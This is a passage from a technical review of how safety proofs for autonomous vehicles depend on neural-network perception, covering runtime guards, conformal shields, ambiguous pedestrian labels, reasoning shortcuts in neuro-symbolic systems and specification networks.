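The third premise is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 30 m is also hard enough at 60 m. It is much less reasonable for steering. If risk means distance from the lane centre, cars near the left and right edges of the lane are equally risky, but steering right moves the first back towards the centre and takes the second out of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to satisfy this premise.

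The tests covered 54 cruise-control scenarios in the CARLA simulator, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one, learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. With this correction, the car was safe in the original nine scenarios and in 33 of the other 45. Those 33 runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car was not simply braking all the time.

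The learned preimage contained the true state in 91.2% of the test data. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the logs contain moments when it did not, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to this. With the same roads, weather and networks, one controller was safe in all 15 of its previously unsafe scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only six. Some controllers may have recovered from a wrong preimage or kept the car in states where the preimage was right.

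### Conformal shields

Scarbro and colleagues get their set of states from conformal prediction, so it contains the true state with a stated probability. Their simulated taxiing robot has 15 possible states and three actions. The shield works as follows:

1. Before operation, a model checker computes the risk of each action in each state. This is the chance of failing within five steps if the robot takes that action and then makes the best possible choices with perfect perception.
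2. The shield permits an action in a state if this risk is at most a limit λ.
3. In operation, the conformal predictor turns each image into a set of possible states.
4. The robot may take only actions that the shield permits in every state in the set.

If the set contains one state that requires a left turn and another that requires a right turn, there may be no action that suits both. The robot then needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling an operator.

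Scarbro and colleagues prove that a robot that perceives perfectly and never gets stuck has at most a 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ chance of failing within n steps. This bound is weak even at the strictest limit they tested, λ = 0.1, where it allows a 65% chance of failure over ten steps and 96% over 30. They prove no guarantee for imperfect perception, because their calibration images come from a robot without the shield.

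They therefore measured the effect with a probabilistic model of the robot. Failure was generally less likely with the shield than with a baseline that used a single estimate. With 95% conformal confidence, the robot also completed its run more often than the baseline in some settings. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs. Part of the reduction in failures at these levels came from the robot getting stuck before it could fail.

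### Two states, one image

Even a sophisticated check can't use information that the image doesn't contain. Suppose two states x₁ and x₂ produce the same image p, and the network's output z = h(p) is true of x₁ but false of x₂. Every neuron has the same value in both states, because the network computes those values from p. A monitor that computes its verdict from p, the neurons or z must therefore give the same verdict in both, so it either accepts a false description in x₂ or rejects a true one in x₁.

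A sound guard must therefore reject every image that could come from a state in which the network's output is false. If the network outputs "no pedestrian" for the whole street, this includes every image with a parked lorry, a hedge or a doorway large enough to hide a person, so the guard would reject most images of city streets. A novelty monitor gives no warning in these cases because such objects are common.

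To build this guard, an engineer would also have to know which states can produce which images. That requires a definition of c, and the lack of one is also why soundness could not be proved.

Set-based methods avoid the contradiction by keeping both x₁ and x₂ in the set, but the car then has to act in a way that is safe in both. Monitors of late layers have even less information than the image contains. In the Audi network, a classifier trained on late neuron values detected traffic in neighbouring lanes little better than chance. A network trained to find the next waypoint tends to discard such details, so a monitor that reads only those neurons can't respond to them.

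### Motion and a second sensor

Two states that look the same now may look different after the car has moved. An object 1 m high at a distance of 10 m looks as tall in an image as a similar object 2 m high at 20 m. After the car has driven 5 m forward, the distances are 5 m and 15 m, and the nearer object looks one and a half times as tall as the other. The car can tell them apart if it knows how far it has driven and the objects haven't moved. If the larger object had also moved 5 m toward the car, the two would still look the same.

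A vehicle can use this systematically by keeping a set of states it might be in. At each step, it works out where those states could lead and keeps only the ones that fit the new output:

Sₜ₊₁ = {f(s, aₜ) : s ∈ Sₜ} ∩ γ(zₜ₊₁),

where aₜ is the action it took. If f is right, the first set contains the true state and every output is sound, then the true state is always in Sₜ. An empty set therefore shows that one of these assumptions is false.

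For example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing no more than 35° from the line moves sideways by at most 0.29 m in a tenth of a second. With a tolerance of 1 m, an estimate of 2 m to the left and another of 2 m to the right a tenth of a second later cannot both be correct. The test does not show which one is wrong, and it misses steady errors. If glare makes every estimate 3 m too far to the left, successive estimates still agree with each other and with the aircraft's motion.

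A second sensor narrows the set in the same way, because the true state has to fit both outputs. Radar can measure the distance to a car that the camera can't detect in glare. The two sensors can mislead the system only if a false state fits both readings, which is less likely if they respond to different physical properties.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether both sensors fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000, and half of each sensor's misses come from spray that blinds both at once. They then fail together in about one frame out of 2,000, or 500 times as often as if their errors were independent. A laser scanner mounted next to the camera can't detect the pedestrian behind the lorry either, because the lorry blocks both sensors. A sensor on a lamp post across the street might detect her.

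### Whether the monitor needs a soundness claim

An engineer who uses a guard to remove false outputs is relying on the condition at the start of this section, which is a soundness claim about the network and guard together. She can't prove it for the real camera because it contains c. If she added a second guard to check the first, she would be relying on the same kind of claim about the network and both guards.

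The monitor may also be a neural network. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) extracts 112 features at each of several points in the perception network and passes them to a trained classifier. The whole process takes about 15 milliseconds per image. Its designers have to ask how often this classifier errs and on which images, just as they did for the perception network.

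A guard can be useful even without a proof. Engineers can measure how often the guarded system accepts a false description. For TaxiNet's heading, the guard reduces the share of all images that lead to an accepted wrong class from 30% to 20%. This result is statistical, so it holds only if the test images are representative of those in use.

Monitors can also help check that premise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring whether the safety argument remains valid, and looking for gradual shifts in the data as well as single unusual inputs. If a monitor that normally rejects 1% of images starts rejecting 5%, the engineers have reason to doubt their old error rates, even if they don't know the cause.

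It is hard to measure how reliably a monitor detects such changes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, stress the need for data from outside the conditions the system was designed for. Engineers can collect images of snow or smoke and count how many the monitor rejects, but the result may not hold for conditions they didn't think to include.

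## Whether the symbol means what the proof takes it to mean

The tests of surrogates and contracts, the confusion matrices and the runtime guards all compare a network's output with a true value. For TaxiNet, that value is a length that anyone can measure. For a pedestrian detector, it is usually a label that a person gave an image after reading instructions. γ(pedestrian) is then the set of situations that the labellers count as "pedestrian", which may differ from the set that a safety proof assumes.

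### One foot on the ground

*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) examines how people label road users in driving datasets. Labelling guides often class people who walk or stand as pedestrians, and people who ride a bicycle or scooter as riders. A cyclist sitting on a bicycle at a red light fits neither description well, so a widely used rule classes anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

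The rule doesn't help when a labeller can't see the person's feet. Schwirten and colleagues give one example in which the left foot is out of view and another in which nobody can tell whether the person is on a vehicle. A further rule could set a default for hidden feet, but they argue that no finite set of rules covers every case. A longer guide also causes mistakes, because labellers can't remember all of it.

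*MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, defines its targets differently. It counts cyclists and skaters among the people a tracker has to follow, but does not penalise a tracker for missing people who are sitting or lying down. A tracker with a perfect score could therefore miss everyone lying in the road.

Some of these disagreements arise because the image is unclear, and others because the meaning of "pedestrian" is. If a distant shape is too blurred to identify, it is still either a person or a post, and somebody could walk over and find out. The state x is either in γ(pedestrian) or not, and only the label is in doubt. But two labellers may both see exactly where the waiting cyclist's feet are and still disagree about whether he is a pedestrian, until someone decides what the word covers.

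That decision can affect the proof. Suppose the cyclist waits at the kerb in plain view with one foot down. By the rule he is a pedestrian, and the network outputs "pedestrian", which is correct by the standard of its test set. The proof assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, so it allows for him to travel up to 10 m in the next five seconds. He pushes off, accelerates at 1 m/s² and travels 12.5 m. The proof doesn't cover this because whoever wrote it was thinking of people on foot. The labelling guide and the proof used a different γ for "pedestrian", and nobody had compared them.

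An engineer can sometimes replace a category such as "pedestrian" with a physical description that a surveyor can check, such as "an object at least half a metre tall within 2 m of the car's path". The proof can then assume that any such object may move at up to 10 m/s, although this means the car will also slow down for fixed objects such as litter bins.

Schwirten and colleagues measure how ambiguous a case is from the answers of several annotators to the question of whether a figure is a human being. If u is the share who can't tell and v is the share of "yes" among the rest, the ambiguity is

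A = 1 − (1 − u) × |2v − 1|.

The value of A is 0 if everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 if nobody can tell. If five annotators answer yes, three answer no and two can't tell, then u = 0.2, v = 0.625 and A = 0.8.

They then removed cases with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from a large set of European street scenes. This set had no repeated annotations, so they estimated ambiguity with a model that predicts how annotators would answer. A detector trained on the remaining cases gave fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, especially people who were partly hidden. Removing ambiguous cases from the *test* set improved every score, whichever way they trained the detector.

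That second result matters for any safety argument that uses an error rate, because the detector was the same before and after. High ambiguity was also associated with heavy occlusion. A woman mostly hidden by a parked van is still a pedestrian, but she may be missing from the test set because annotators couldn't agree on what they saw.

### A car that swaps two symbols

A neuro-symbolic system uses a network to compute symbols from an image and fixed logical rules to derive an answer from those symbols. Labelling every symbol is expensive, so engineers often train the network with labels for only the final answers and expect the rules to force each symbol to have its intended meaning.

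*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how a symbol can fail to mean what the proof takes it to mean. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose its network outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Either symbol makes the car stop, so it still stops whenever it should. The same network is then used in an ambulance, which may pass a red light on an emergency call if there are no pedestrians. On such a call, if there are pedestrians but no red light, the network outputs only "red light" and the ambulance doesn't stop.

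| In the street | Network's output | Car | Ambulance on a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | goes | goes |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | stops | stops without need |
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | stops | drives at the pedestrian |
| Both | both | stops | stops |

The network is unsound for the intended γ because it outputs "red light" on streets that have none, but it is sound for a γ with the two entries swapped. No one can tell from a record of the car's stops, however long, which γ the network fits. A proof that the car stops whenever either symbol is true holds for both.

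Marconato and colleagues call such a swap a reasoning shortcut. Their 2023 definition covers any network that fits the training answers as well as possible but whose symbols differ from the true ones. A later survey, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, restates it in terms of the symbols alone. Write s for the true values of all the symbols in a scene, ρ(s) for the values the network reports, and β(s) for the answer that the rules give. In the simplest case, where the network always reports the same values for the same s, ρ is a reasoning shortcut if

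1. ρ(s) ≠ s for at least one s,
2. some network of the chosen design can compute ρ, and
3. β(ρ(s)) = β(s) for every s that occurs in the training data.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts like the swap, which give the rules an unintended reading, from those that satisfy a rule trivially. If the only rule is "if there is a pedestrian, stop", a network can satisfy it by never reporting a pedestrian.

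### Counting the shortcuts

Because the definition involves only symbols and rules, an engineer can count the possible shortcuts before training. With two symbols, a scene has four possible values of s, and ρ can send each to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The car goes only if both symbols are false, so ρ must map that case to itself. The other three cases all lead to a stop, and ρ may send each to any of those three. That leaves 3³ = 27 maps that always give the right action. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

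The number of maps that fit every answer grows very fast with the number of symbols. With a third symbol, "green light", there are eight cases. If the car may go only when the light is green, not red, and nobody is in the road, one case leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". Then 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit every answer, even if the training data include all eight cases.

Extra rules reduce the number of shortcuts. Suppose the engineer trains the two-symbol network on the ambulance's actions as well as the car's, with a reliable signal for emergencies. A scene with only a red light means "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance in an emergency, and only the correct output gives both actions. A scene with a pedestrian means "stop" for both vehicles, so the network must report the pedestrian but may be wrong about the light. Four maps remain, and three of them are shortcuts, but none misreports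 a pedestrian. This requires training examples of ambulances stopping for people.

More varied data can have the same effect. In an example from the survey, a network reads pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. If the training set contains just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

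The swap is also impossible if the network computes "red light" only from the part of the image that shows the traffic light, and "pedestrian" only from the part that shows the crossing. In the two-symbol example, this design removes all 26 shortcuts. But Marconato and colleagues note that finding those parts in driving scenes takes either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or another detection network, which can introduce its own errors.

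For larger problems, nobody can count the possible readings by hand. The survey describes a tool called countrss, which turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The survey also reports a 2026 procedure by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether the rules allow only the intended reading. Either method can show an engineer that her rules are too loose before she trains the network.

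### What follows if there are none

A theorem that the survey takes from Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) gives conditions under which a count of zero guarantees correct symbols. The image must determine the true symbols, and the symbols must determine the right answer. The rules must also make a network less certain when it splits its probability between two readings with different answers than when it puts all its probability on one. If these conditions hold and the count is zero, any network that fits the answers as well as possible, given unlimited data, reports every symbol correctly.

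This is a proof about what symbols mean, and it requires no labels for them. But its first condition fails for the pedestrian behind the lorry, and the theorem covers only networks that fit the answers perfectly, which no driving network does.

Another result in the survey, by Wang and colleagues, does allow for errors. It applies when an input consists of *k* separate parts, the same network reads each part, and the rules never give the same answer for two different symbols repeated *k* times. The error rate for symbols is at most on the order of the *k*th root of the error rate for answers. With two parts, one wrong answer in 10,000 could still mean one wrong symbol in 100, up to a constant factor, so an engineer who needs reliable symbols has to get the answers right far more often than the symbols.

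### How often networks take shortcuts

Networks rarely avoided shortcuts by luck in the 2023 experiments. Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining a network with rules, and for each they trained networks until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly. The first task was to say whether the sum of three bits was odd or even. The network received the true bits as input and only had to pass them on, but every network learned a shortcut. The second task was to add two handwritten digits, and between 83% and 100% of the networks learned a shortcut, although the training data contained every pair of digits. No network learned a shortcut when it had to read each bit or digit separately.

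Reading the digits separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In a third test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. One method had an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits. Labeling some digits and applying two other remedies raised the digit score to 96.2 with one of the other methods, but only to 47.2 with this one.

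The test closest to a real vehicle used BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 symbols, such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and four actions.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A network trained on the symbol labels alone scored 60.3 for symbols, so about 60 seems to be the most this design can achieve on these images. Training on actions lowered the symbol score by a third and raised the action score by three points. An engineer who chose between the two networks by action score would therefore pick the one with the worse symbols. The task's rules also require "road clear" to be true exactly when "obstacle" is false, but a network that misses an obstacle and reports a clear road still satisfies this rule.

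Labels didn't fully solve the problem either. For many images, the annotators marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, so the network learned to report them as absent.

### From metres to network inputs

A specification can also change meaning between the engineer and the verifier. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe a car in a crosswind on a straight road 6 m wide. A neural network adjusts the car's sideways velocity using the last two readings from a position sensor. The researchers wanted to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m.

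The proof has three parts:

1. Any controller that meets a certain requirement, stated in metres, keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a translated version of the requirement, stated in the network's own numbers, also meets the one in metres.
3. The trained network meets the translated version.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof with the computer's help, are good at the first part, and automatic network verifiers are good at the third. Neither is suited to the second part, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the embedding gap.

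The requirement in metres is as follows. If the current reading r and the previous reading r′ are both within 3.25 m of the centre (half the road plus the sensor error), the change in velocity a must satisfy

−1.25 < a + 2r − r′ < 1.25.

The network doesn't receive metres. Its inputs are rescaled so that −4 m becomes 0 and 4 m becomes 1, which means v = (r + 4)/8. The limits of ±3.25 m turn into 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the requirement becomes

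2.75 < a + 16v − 8v′ < 5.25.

A road engineer could check the first formula but would be unlikely to spot a wrong number in the second. Without a common tool, somebody has to write the requirement separately for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover, then judge informally whether the three versions agree. The Vehicle tool generates all three from one requirement written in metres. Its developers have proved that the translations for training and for the network verifier are sound.

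This closes the gap for the wind-blown car because the link between a reading and a network input is one line of arithmetic. The tool can't do the same for "pedestrian". Daggitt and colleagues say their method does not easily apply to computer vision, where nobody has clearly defined what counts as correct. Their proof begins after perception. If a camera and a network supplied the car's position, the 0.25 m figure would become a perception contract.

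### A second network as the definition

Since nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, some verifiers use another network in place of the formula. A trained network is a mathematical object, so a proof can refer to it.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the stand-in is the classifier that recognises bends for Audi. Cheng and colleagues call it an input property characterizer. Their theorem about steering applies to images of right-hand bends only if the classifier is right about every image, which they state as an assumption of "perfect generalization" from the training data.

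They also consider what the proof still guarantees if the assumption fails. If the classifier misses a real right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Reporting a bend that isn't there is harmless, because the proof then just covers an image it didn't need to. Suppose 20% of images show right-hand bends and the classifier misses 5% of these. Then 1% of all images show a bend that the proof does not cover, so the guarantee is statistical.

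The bends that the classifier misses may also be the dangerous ones, because the classifier uses the same neurons that determine the steering. If glare makes a right-hand bend produce the neuron values typical of a left-hand one, the network steers left and the classifier does not detect a right-hand bend. The theorem remains true because it does not cover that image.

A separately trained network avoids this particular fault. Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed such specification networks in 2022 under the name of neuro-symbolic verification. As Marconato and colleagues describe the approach, a third party supplies a network that recognises the relevant concepts, and the verifier translates both networks into logic. Write q for the specification network and h for the network under test. A typical theorem would be

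if q(p) = pedestrian, then h(p) = pedestrian, for every image p.

The theorem doesn't refer to the camera or the street, so a verifier can prove it outright. It implies that q misses every pedestrian h misses, so h misses no more pedestrians than q does, in any weather and on any street. An engineer with good evidence that q misses fewer than one in 10,000 can therefore apply that figure to h without testing h again, and can do so after every retraining for which the proof succeeds.

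By the same argument, agreement between the two networks is evidence of truth only to the extent that q is reliable, and the proof gives no evidence that it is. Whenever h misses a pedestrian, q does too, so the networks agree on every image where h's mistake could kill someone. If q had learned its symbols from a car's stops and swapped the ones for pedestrians and red lights, a theorem that the car always stops for pedestrians would actually show that it always stops for red lights.

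The verifier also has to analyse q and h together. A specification network much more reliable than the one under test will probably be larger, and may be too large for the verifier to handle.

Marconato and colleagues recommend training several networks on the same answers and comparing their symbols. If the task has no shortcuts, networks that fit the answers perfectly must agree, so disagreement reveals a shortcut. But the networks may also agree because they all learned the same shortcut, so a method called bears trains them to differ from each other. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while both agree about green lights. The engineer then knows which symbols she can't trust, but not which network is right.

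Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, offer another way to evaluate a predicate. An engineer can give such a model the labelling rule in words and ask whether anyone in the picture has at least one foot on the ground. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a report on one such model, prints the model's reasoning about driving scenes next to the dataset's answers. One question is whether anything has stopped to the front left of a pedestrian. The model's output states that a bus might be moving but that a truck is "definitely stopped", and answers yes. This matches the dataset's answer, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the scene, because a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right and a still image doesn't show whether a truck is moving.

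Nobody has a theorem about what such a model's label "pedestrian" refers to, and models of this kind are far too large for today's network verifiers. Their answers are best treated as quick annotations whose error rate someone still has to measure against human labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that the models can get even basic concepts wrong, and that using them to label training data may add a lot of noise. It would also make them unreliable as a check on the detector, because a detector trained on a model's labels learns to reproduce its mistakes. The two would probably agree about the waiting cyclist even if the labelling guide put him in the other class.
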